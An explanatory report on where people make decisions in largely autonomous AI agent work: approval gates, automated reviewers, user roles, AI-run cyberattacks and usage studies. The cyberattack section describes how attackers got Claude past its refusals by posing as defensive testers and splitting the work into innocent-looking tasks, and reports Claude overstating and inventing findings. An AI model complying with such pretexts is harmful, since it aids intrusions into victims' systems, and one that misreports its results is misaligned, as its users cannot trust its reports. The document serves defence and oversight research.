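# Human decision points in largely autonomous AI agent workflows

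## Where a person can enter an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing files. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it has finished or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from conventional automation on the grounds that an agent works out for itself how to reach the goal instead of following a fixed script.

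People now give agents jobs that run for hours and may make only a few decisions themselves during each job. Even a small programming task shows where those decisions occur.

### One task from request to finished change

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might run the project's automated tests to see which ones fail, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. Each of these steps is a tool call, a single action the agent takes through a tool.

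For each of the six steps, the model only produces a request that names a tool and its input. The harness, the software around the model, passes the request on, blocks it, or pauses for a person's decision. The harness then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, lists the belief that the model executes tools directly as a common misunderstanding about coding agents. The distinction matters for oversight because a person can step in between the model's request and its effect.

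Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* is the harness, *E* is the environment in which the actions take effect (here the developer's computer and whatever it connects to), and *U* is the user or institution that delegates authority. The same model can produce different results under a different harness, so how far an agent may safely work unattended depends on more than the model. Zhu and Cai also distinguish *U* from the people affected by the work. If the project is an online shop, for example, a bad fix affects customers who delegated nothing.

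OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request. A person who had to rule on each one would gain little by delegating the work. A workflow therefore has fewer decision points than tool calls. A decision point is a moment when a person's choice determines what the agent does next. Some decision points are approval gates, where the workflow cannot continue until a person agrees.

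### Seven decision points

| Decision point | Who starts it | Does the agent wait? | What is still open or reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and permissions | The person | It has not started | Everything |
| Approving a plan | The agent, once it has a plan | Yes | Nearly everything, since the agent has only explored |
| Approving an action | The harness, at a call that needs permission | Yes | The pending call; earlier calls have already taken effect |
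| Answering a question | The agent | Yes | The choice in question and all that depends on it |
| Interrupting | The person | No | Most file edits, but few effects on outside systems |
| Handling a blocked action | The automated reviewer | Usually not | The blocked action, which has not run |
| Accepting the result | The agent, by finishing | It has finished | Whatever has stayed inside the project |

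The developer first decides, before the agent makes any tool calls, what it should achieve and what it may do. OpenAI divides Codex's permissions into two layers. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. Three policies are common. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it; under "never", it doesn't ask. Settings like "never", which let actions run without asking the person, are forms of auto-approve.

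Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no user can settle everything at this stage, because new sub-goals appear during the work, outside conditions change, and the agent has to replan. Many permissions also depend on context that a list of forbidden commands does not capture. For example, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a folder depends on how that project uses them. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 16 let users set the agent's scope, 14 let them write policy rules, and 15 ask for approval during the run.

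Plan approval requires a person to accept an agent's proposed work before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, as Anthropic describes it, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan, and in most configurations it cannot edit the source until the developer accepts. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to keep planning. A developer who accepts the plan also chooses how much to see afterwards, either letting the agent proceed with few prompts or reviewing each edit by hand. Approval has to be explicit, and the UT Austin slides list the idea that a good plan carries implicit approval to implement it as another misunderstanding.

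An action approval is a person's permission for a single tool call, given before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before editing files or running most shell commands (instructions typed to the computer's operating system), but it can read project files without asking. In the six-step example, the edit would bring up a prompt, and so would each of the two test runs unless the developer had already put the test command on a list of trusted commands. The harness then shows the tool and its exact input and pauses the work. According to Anthropic's documentation for programmers building their own agents, a request can stay pending indefinitely.

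Besides simply approving or rejecting a call, a person can change the input before it runs, reject the call with a reason that the agent then takes into account, point the agent to an alternative, or replace the instruction altogether. A person can also choose to approve and remember, which adds a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt in future. This changes the agent's permissions, which belong to the first decision point, even though the prompt is about one command. People approve nearly all the requests they see, so they can easily add such a rule without much thought.

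The agent can also pause the work through the same mechanism to ask for information rather than permission. For example, if the failing test expects prices rounded to whole cents and the code keeps fractions of a cent, only the developer knows which is wrong. Claude Code can ask up to four multiple-choice questions at a time. According to Anthropic, the hard part is distinguishing what the agent can look up from what only the user can settle. Products draw this line differently. Claude Code's auto mode, which removes routine permission prompts, also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

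Developers can interrupt an agent on their own initiative, but they have to be watching to notice a problem, such as the agent editing the tests instead of the code. Pressing the escape key cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. If the developer types a correction instead, the agent finishes its current calls, reads the message and adjusts before the next step.

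How much a person can repair by interrupting an agent depends on what the agent has already done. Claude Code saves snapshots of files, called checkpoints, that the developer can restore. According to Anthropic, checkpoints cover changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but miss changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents, which are other agents that take over part of a job. To undo those, the developer needs version control software such as Git, which keeps a project's history. Neither checkpoints nor version control can restore a remote database or recall a sent message. From here on, "irreversible action" means an action whose effects nobody can undo with reasonable effort, such as sending an email or deleting data that has no backup.

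The sixth decision point exists only where an automated reviewer has replaced the person at the gate. An automated reviewer is a model or classifier that judges an agent's action before it runs. Anthropic introduced one as an option with *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and in current versions most interactive sessions start in that mode. Edits inside the project go through without review and a classifier checks most commands, so the developer in the example might see no prompt.

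When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and carries on, while the developer gets a notification and can approve the action for the agent to retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that OpenAI built for Codex. A separate agent judges requests to leave the sandbox, and after a refusal Codex either finds a safer route or stops and asks the user. Any reviewer, human or automated, has a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags.

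The last point at which a person can enter is when the change is finished. The developer reads the diff, a line-by-line listing of what the agent altered, and decides whether to keep it. Teams often also use a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Claude Code's classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. If the work consists only of edits to files under version control, the developer can still discard it at this stage. If the agent has also altered a live database, rejecting the diff doesn't undo that. Zhu and Cai describe asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

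Most of this applies outside programming too. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that lets a person step in at much the same points. In its example, an employee uses the agent to book a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the booking link and pick-up spot in the plan, takes over the browser to choose another seat, enters the payment details and approves the booking, then traces the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

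### Five roles for the user

A product rarely gives all seven decision points equal weight, and the balance among them determines the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five such roles. It compares them using the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- An operator plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked, and completes lines of code.
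- A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and splits the tasks with it, say by giving it the reading and keeping the data analysis. The collaborator can take over the agent's part at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further; the user can comment, pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
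- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a consequential action signed off. It displays its plan without seeking comments.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and traces the roles to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. A person can also change roles. Someone who rewrites a plan in Claude Code acts as a collaborator, and may be closer to an approver an hour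 later.

The distinction between approver and observer matters most for what follows, because it determines what happens when the person does nothing. An agent at an approval gate waits until the person approves the action, whereas a supervised agent proceeds unless the person stops it, so supervision works as a safeguard only if the person notices the problem and reacts in time. A supervisor can have more power than Feng and colleagues give their observer. For example, a developer who interrupts Claude Code can redirect the agent as well as stop it, but the agent still proceeds if the developer does nothing. Many arrangements use both approval and supervision, as when a developer approves a plan and can still intervene while the agent carries it out.

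Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only simple human approval to reach some outcome may be about as risky as one that needs none. They leave open how to keep people from approving requests without reviewing them, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

### Should oversight concentrate on the decisions that remain?

As agents take on longer work, human decisions make up a smaller part of it. One response is to concentrate monitoring, approvals and the person's closest attention on the decisions that remain. That would spare people a stream of routine requests and the resulting approval fatigue, or decline in attention. It would also make oversight depend heavily on a few decisions, and on having picked the right ones.

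There are four main approaches to human oversight of an agent's work, and an organisation can combine them, although they compete for the same time and money. The first is to concentrate human judgment on consequential steps, which fits Zhu and Cai's suggestion that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies. The second, which Trębacz and colleagues put into practice, is to have an automated reviewer handle the review gate and call a person only for what it cannot resolve. The third is to monitor the whole course of the agent's work, during or after the run, because harm can also arise in steps that no gate covers. The fourth is to make actions reversible and contained so that a wrong decision does limited damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a partial example, in which the company requires its own coding agents to stay inside a sandbox and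 restricts which network destinations they can reach.

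## What human operators still decide in AI-run cyberattacks

Like other users, spies and criminals who use agents have to choose which steps to leave to the software and which to decide themselves. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

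Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a post accompanying a longer report of the same name, states that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. If an attack depends on so few human decisions, defenders might try to detect the attack by watching for those decisions. Whether that could work depends on what the operators were deciding and who could observe it.

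### The GTG-1002 campaign, phase by phase

The operators built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate in isolation. The framework tracked the attack as a whole, so no copy needed information about the purpose of its task. In the longer report, Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What the AI did | What people decided |
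|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting the campaign | Very little | Which organisations to attack, and what to tell the model |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Surveyed the systems of several targets in parallel | Little or nothing |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found weaknesses, tested them and wrote up the results | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| 4. Using stolen credentials | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them to go further, especially into sensitive systems |
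| 5. Collecting data | Searched the data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the whole operation | Apparently, whether to pass the access on to other teams |

An operator began by entering a target. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators got it to cooperate by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the target without guidance. The next human decision came after it had found a weakness and written a report for the operator to review.

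Anthropic reports how long the AI and the operator each spent on two stretches of work. In the first, the AI spent one to four hours finding a weakness, getting in and looking around, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, the AI spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator's time was about 4 or 5 per cent of the AI's. That is well below the 10 to 20 per cent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, presumably because the total also covers work such as choosing targets and checking results.

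The arrangement resembles Claude Code's plan mode, except that GTG-1002's agents had done much more before asking for approval. Before the operator approved the break-in, the AI had already tested on the target whether it would work. In the database example, before the operator approved what to take, the AI had logged in with stolen credentials, created an account through which the attackers could return, and downloaded the results to what Anthropic calls a local system. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), differs slightly in reporting that a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine, so the earlier copy may have been an intermediate one. On either account, the attack was already well advanced by the time the operator gave approval.

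The AI tried stolen logins across the network without the operators approving each one. The operators reviewed the collected logins and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Codex's "on-request" policy similarly reduces how much attention a developer has to give.

The operators kept checking partly because they could not trust Claude's output. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic concluded that the attackers had to validate every result, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, repeats that conclusion.

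The AI's unreliability explains only some of the decisions left to people. Better models, or software that tries each password, can remove the need for a person to check whether a stolen password works. What the group's sponsor wants determines which company to spy on and which of its documents are worth having. The AI can sort the documents, as it did here, but a more accurate model would still need someone to tell it what to look for.

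### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used. Its report on the campaign also recommends that security teams adopt AI. Anthropic named no victims. Outside experts objected within days. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders search their own networks for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

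There is also some reason to be cautious about the numbers. Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish the calculation. The figure of "4-6" decisions appears in the short post but not in the longer report, and neither document lists the decisions. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the post's description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

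Later papers, such as *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a system for automated network defence, cite Anthropic for the count of four to six and add no evidence of their own. More generally, evidence about attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show how far AI is responsible for a trend, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI.

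These doubts are mostly about how much the AI did. If Tentler is right that it did less, people probably made more than the four to six decisions Anthropic counted. Nobody has suggested that the AI chose the targets or approved the break-in.

### How the human part has shrunk

In an extortion case that Anthropic identified in June 2025 and called "vibe hacking", attackers used Claude but directed the operation throughout. In the GTG-1002 campaign only a few months later, human operators intervened much less often, even though the attack was larger.

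When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026, there were no reports of AI carrying out a real attack from end to end. According to the report, this was because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. People therefore set the strategy, divided the work into manageable parts and stepped in when something went wrong. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them.

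GTG-1002 was also unusual for its time. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. Of these, 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, against a median of 16. Dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk used about as many. The group stood out because it had linked the stages of an attack, so the AI could decide what to probe next without waiting for the operator.

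The same study suggests that attackers were handing over more of the work to AI. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic designed the rating itself, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

By September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to Riley's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), which reports on that month's edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). That finding covers attackers' tools and excludes cases such as the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents whose operators intended no attack. One China-linked group had tried to build an automated framework for the early stages of an intrusion with Google's Gemini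 models, but Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets before it got further. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) also describes agents that coordinated parts of an attack under human direction.

Human operators sometimes give these agents very little direction. In one campaign, the attackers broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a set of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The attackers had already written many of their decisions into the instructions, much as a developer sets an agent's goal and permissions before it starts.

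At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered advice on defending against attackers who used security-testing agent frameworks to carry out highly automated intrusions. On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of weaknesses "without a human in the loop". According to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026), the attackers' program, exploit_agent, was found on an exposed server along with data from its victims. It monitored security updates to popular web software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, then wrote and ran an attack on that flaw. The victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

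Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the operation as running without a person at any stage, but the sentence Otto quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting weaknesses. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the finding alongside the company's AI defence product.

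Even by Google's description, people still had to make decisions. Someone built the system and chose what kind of software it would monitor, and someone had to supply the accounts. The configuration file included a comment with instructions to enter API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service such as a hosted model, "right here, not in the chat". Someone also had to choose what to do with the stolen data and the access. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and removing rival attackers' tools, but neither Riley nor Otto reports whether a person or an agent ran them.

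These decisions come before or after the break-in, whereas GTG-1002's operators also made decisions during it. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the two groups also had different goals. A spy inside a government agency has reason to check before each risky step, because a clumsy move can expose the whole operation and no other target can replace that agency. Errors matter less to someone attacking large numbers of websites, because little is lost when one attempt fails and software can check by itself whether an attempt worked. Otto mentions that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the repair of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that most were non-functional and probably written by AI. Human approvals may therefore last longer in espionage than in mass exploitation.

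Other attackers used agents for more limited purposes. According to Riley, Google saw one group use a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and another use a customised platform to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. In late November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on several more campaigns in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. In these campaigns, attackers automated intrusions with autonomous agents and standard tools.

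### Who can see the operator's decisions

The company that hosts the model can best see the operator's decisions, because its servers receive both the agent's report and the operator's reply. Yet Anthropic says the sustained nature of GTG-1002's attack triggered detection, so it did not catch the group by spotting an approval. It says it then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations.

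An approval is hard to recognise in isolation. It may be a "go ahead" in reply to a summary of what looks like a security test, and legitimate testers send such messages every day. The AI's activity between the operator's decisions is more distinctive. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic, the provider with the closest view of GTG-1002, is developing signals to detect long runs of autonomous steps, changes of direction that the AI decides on itself, and operations that rely on connected tools.

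The operator reads the findings and approves the next step on the attackers' side, so the victim's network records only the actions that follow. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, reports interviews with security experts who saw almost no observable difference between autonomous and human-directed AI in single actions, such as the response to a firewall block. A pause of a few minutes might in principle indicate that an operator was approving a step, but an attacker's software can pause for many other reasons.

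Victims can detect the automation itself. Riley reports that unrestricted autonomous execution leaves a noisy trail, which for now makes the frameworks easier to detect. Dekel and Fakterman also found "distinct operational traces" in the campaigns they tracked. One of the experts in *Signals in the Noise* recalled an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which no rational human attacker would have done. Another expert said that human attackers normally deal with other people, for example by buying stolen credentials or sharing infrastructure. Investigators who watch those markets may learn of an operator's decision that neither the model provider nor the victim could see. However, the same expert thought that an AI acting alone could carry out a whole attack without such dealings.

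Attackers can also avoid relying on an AI provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this puts their use of AI "outside any oversight". By September 2026, Google suspected a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of installing such a model in cloud systems it had already broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). This would have given the group free computing power and let it avoid some of the monitoring done by commercial AI services.

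Detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security, and Ticong advises organisations to trace any unexplained use of computing power to a known owner. Since the model runs on the victim's machines in such a case, a victim that notices it might be able to recover what the operators typed into it.

Exploit_agent used both hosted and local models, so no single provider may have seen all of its work. For now, attackers give up some capability when they run their own models. *Sovereign by necessity* describes the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks as real but narrowing. As it narrows, providers will probably see operators' decisions in fewer of the attacks that matter.

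### Why the attacker's gate gives the defender no veto

Seeing every one of these decisions would help a defender less than the word "gate" suggests, because in the GTG-1002 campaign the gate required the attacker's approval. A defender who knew the AI was waiting for an answer could not supply one. If the defender did nothing, the operator would approve the step and the attack would continue. The defender would therefore have to intervene as a supervisor does, since they could not stop the attack by withholding approval.

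A provider can do more because it can ban the account. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now also have safeguards that block some prohibited requests as they arrive. Because the provider runs the model, it can intervene at any request, whether or not the operator is making a decision at that moment. Waiting for the operator's next decision would only give the AI more time, which in the database example would have meant several more hours of work inside the victim's systems.

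Providers can veto one human decision, which is who gets an account. Even exploit_agent needed someone to enter keys, and a provider can check who is asking for access and why. Anthropic now has a verification programme for security professionals, which handles requests for some riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. An attacker can still try to pose as a security professional, as GTG-1002's operators did with the model, or use a stolen account or an open-weight model.

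Attackers can also change where in an attack they make decisions. GTG-1002's operators chose where to pause, but if pausing began to get attackers caught, others could write their instructions in advance or accept more mistakes. Attackers will keep approval gates only as long as they help the attack, whereas a company that uses them for safety has reason to keep them even when they slow the work down.

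Defenders can add their own checks at the same steps. GTG-1002's operators wanted a say in whether the AI used stolen credentials on sensitive systems and in what data it took. Both steps depend on something the victim controls. eSecurity Planet recommends, among other measures, phishing-resistant login checks, regular replacement of credentials, and accounts with no more access than they need. An organisation could also require a second employee to approve any large data export. These controls work the same way whether a person or an AI is behind the attempt, and the defender doesn't need to see the attacker's conversation with the model.

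A gate that relies on the defender's staff also has to keep up with the attack. According to *BlueSTAR*, defenders have automated threat detection and the execution of responses, but human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. That division of labour worked while attacks moved at human speed. Riley describes a campaign in which the attackers went from a first foothold to administrator control of a network within minutes, and analysts believe it relied on AI-written exploits. An analyst who spends as long on an alert as GTG-1002's operators spent on an approval could respond too late.

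*BlueSTAR* proposes automating the analyst's decision as well. The defence then depends on how often the system misses attacks and how often it raises false alarms, which could lock out employees who have done nothing wrong. An organisation could limit the harm from false alarms by letting software take steps that are easy to undo, such as suspending a login, and having an analyst decide on lasting ones, such as wiping a server.

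## What people still decide in ordinary agent work

Anthropic has fuller records of ordinary work in Claude Code than it had of the GTG-1002 campaign, and can follow a session from the first request to the last. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) uses those records to examine how often people step in and how their habits change with experience.

Because the Claude Code data is overwhelmingly about programming, the researchers also sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of other customers use to run their own agents. They could not link one API request to the next, so they studied each call in isolation. Privacy constraints also kept them from reading the underlying conversations. Claude classified the calls, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

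### How long Claude Code works between human inputs

In this study, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat.

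Turn length rose smoothly even though Anthropic released new models during the period. The researchers infer that the rise came partly from better models and partly from users trusting the agent with bigger jobs. But turn length is only a rough measure of independence, since a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude itself judged success. These counts are hardly comparable to the four to six human decisions Anthropic counted in each GTG-1002 campaign, because a campaign involved many hours of AI work and a session can be over in minutes.

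Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. The company earns more when people delegate more, so this conclusion deserves more caution than the measurements behind it.

### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of them on full auto-approve. By around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

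The two trends are compatible if interrupting an agent isn't a sign of distrust. A new user whose agent asks before every edit can object at the prompt, and so seldom needs to stop the agent halfway through. Users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt the agent to correct it. They now supervise the agent's actions instead of approving each one.

Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help to continue alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code (7 per cent), or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). None of these categories is specifically about danger, although a correction could include stopping a harmful command.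 The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how often people steer the work.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Some of them must be, but the rate does not measure how many of the uninterrupted 91 per cent of turns anyone watched, or how many of those turns needed stopping. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

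The comparison may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start.

### Human involvement in a million tool calls

In the API sample, about 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73 per cent of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in difficult work. Claude found some human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

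Human involvement "in some way" is a broad category. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating that person's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

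About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, were irreversible. If software could reliably identify those calls, a person could concentrate on them and check every irreversible action while reviewing less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

That share is an average, though, and nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where agents make many file edits that developers can easily undo. The share would be much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails. Claude also had to judge each action only from its immediate context. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample really took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

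Reversible actions can be risky too. A team can usually withdraw a bad bug fix, but customers may already have lost orders by then. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups of actions, with an average rating from Claude of 3.6 on a ten-point scale where 1 means a mistake would have no consequences.

### What has changed since the study

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

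The auto-approval figures are the most outdated. During the February study, Claude Code asked for permission by default, so users had to choose auto-approve. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so a session without permission prompts is no longer evidence that the user has come to trust the agent.

Turn length has also become less informative because it covers only interactive sessions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists newer features such as background sessions, scheduled jobs and teams of agents that work through a queue of tasks. The person steps in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

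Some newer evidence on interventions comes from outside Anthropic. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a case study of Zafin AIOS, a vendor's system for running agents, on two pieces of financial software. People had to steer, correct or guide the work an average of 2.9 times per request (median 2).

Requests for the software used to negotiate client deals averaged more rounds of work than requests for the pricing software (9.4 against 6.7) but slightly fewer human interventions (2.6 against 3). The system may have resolved many of the repeated attempts without human help.

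### Why most business agents stop after a few steps

In other kinds of business, people seem to intervene in agents' work much sooner. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems already in production or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. In the survey, 68 per cent of the deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered that question, so the percentages represent about 41 and 28 systems.

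Developers mostly set these limits deliberately. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, they had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent works out how to complete each task, but its developers chose the order. Another agent investigates faults in live systems and can only read data, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to change.

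Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They gathered the data between April and November 2025. Models have since improved a great deal, and developers may now let agents take more steps.

A difference in what they count helps reconcile Pan and colleagues' results with Anthropic's. Pan and colleagues count systems, so a coding agent that makes thousands of tool calls has the same weight as a customer service agent that makes four. Anthropic's API sample counts calls, which gives the coding agent far more weight. Most agents may therefore stop early even though a large share of all agent activity comes from those that don't. Most Claude Code turns are also short.

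### What people decided in four large projects

Averages don't show the most ambitious uses. In 2026, several organisations published accounts of projects in which agents wrote nearly everything. The table lists what people decided in four of them, with separate rows for two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Project | Decided beforehand | Decided during the run or at its end | Automatic check |
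|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, rewritten in Rust | To translate the whole program at once and stay close to the original; the translation rules; a trial on three files | Changes to the agents' instructions; whether the tests had really run; when to merge; when to release | Existing test suite |
| GitHub Copilot's runtime, rewritten in Rust | To move in stages while releases continued | Whether to accept the changes in 128 pull requests | Automated tests |
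| Fermat's Last Theorem, August | Which theorem to prove | A change of platform; which parts deserved priority | Proof checker |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, later run | 60 statements to prove, definitions, 47 proved lemmas, a one-sentence sketch, the agents' roles and limits | Nothing about the mathematics | Proof checker |
| Classification of finite simple groups | A blueprint of the proof | How to direct the teams of agents; how to get round a flawed published argument | Proof checker |

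Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the job took 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is another account from the agent's developer.

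Sumner decided at the start that the agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual move would need a lot of temporary code, and that they would stay close to the original so the team could still maintain the result. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map patterns from one language to the other. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide, which Sumner read through. Before running the agents on all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three.

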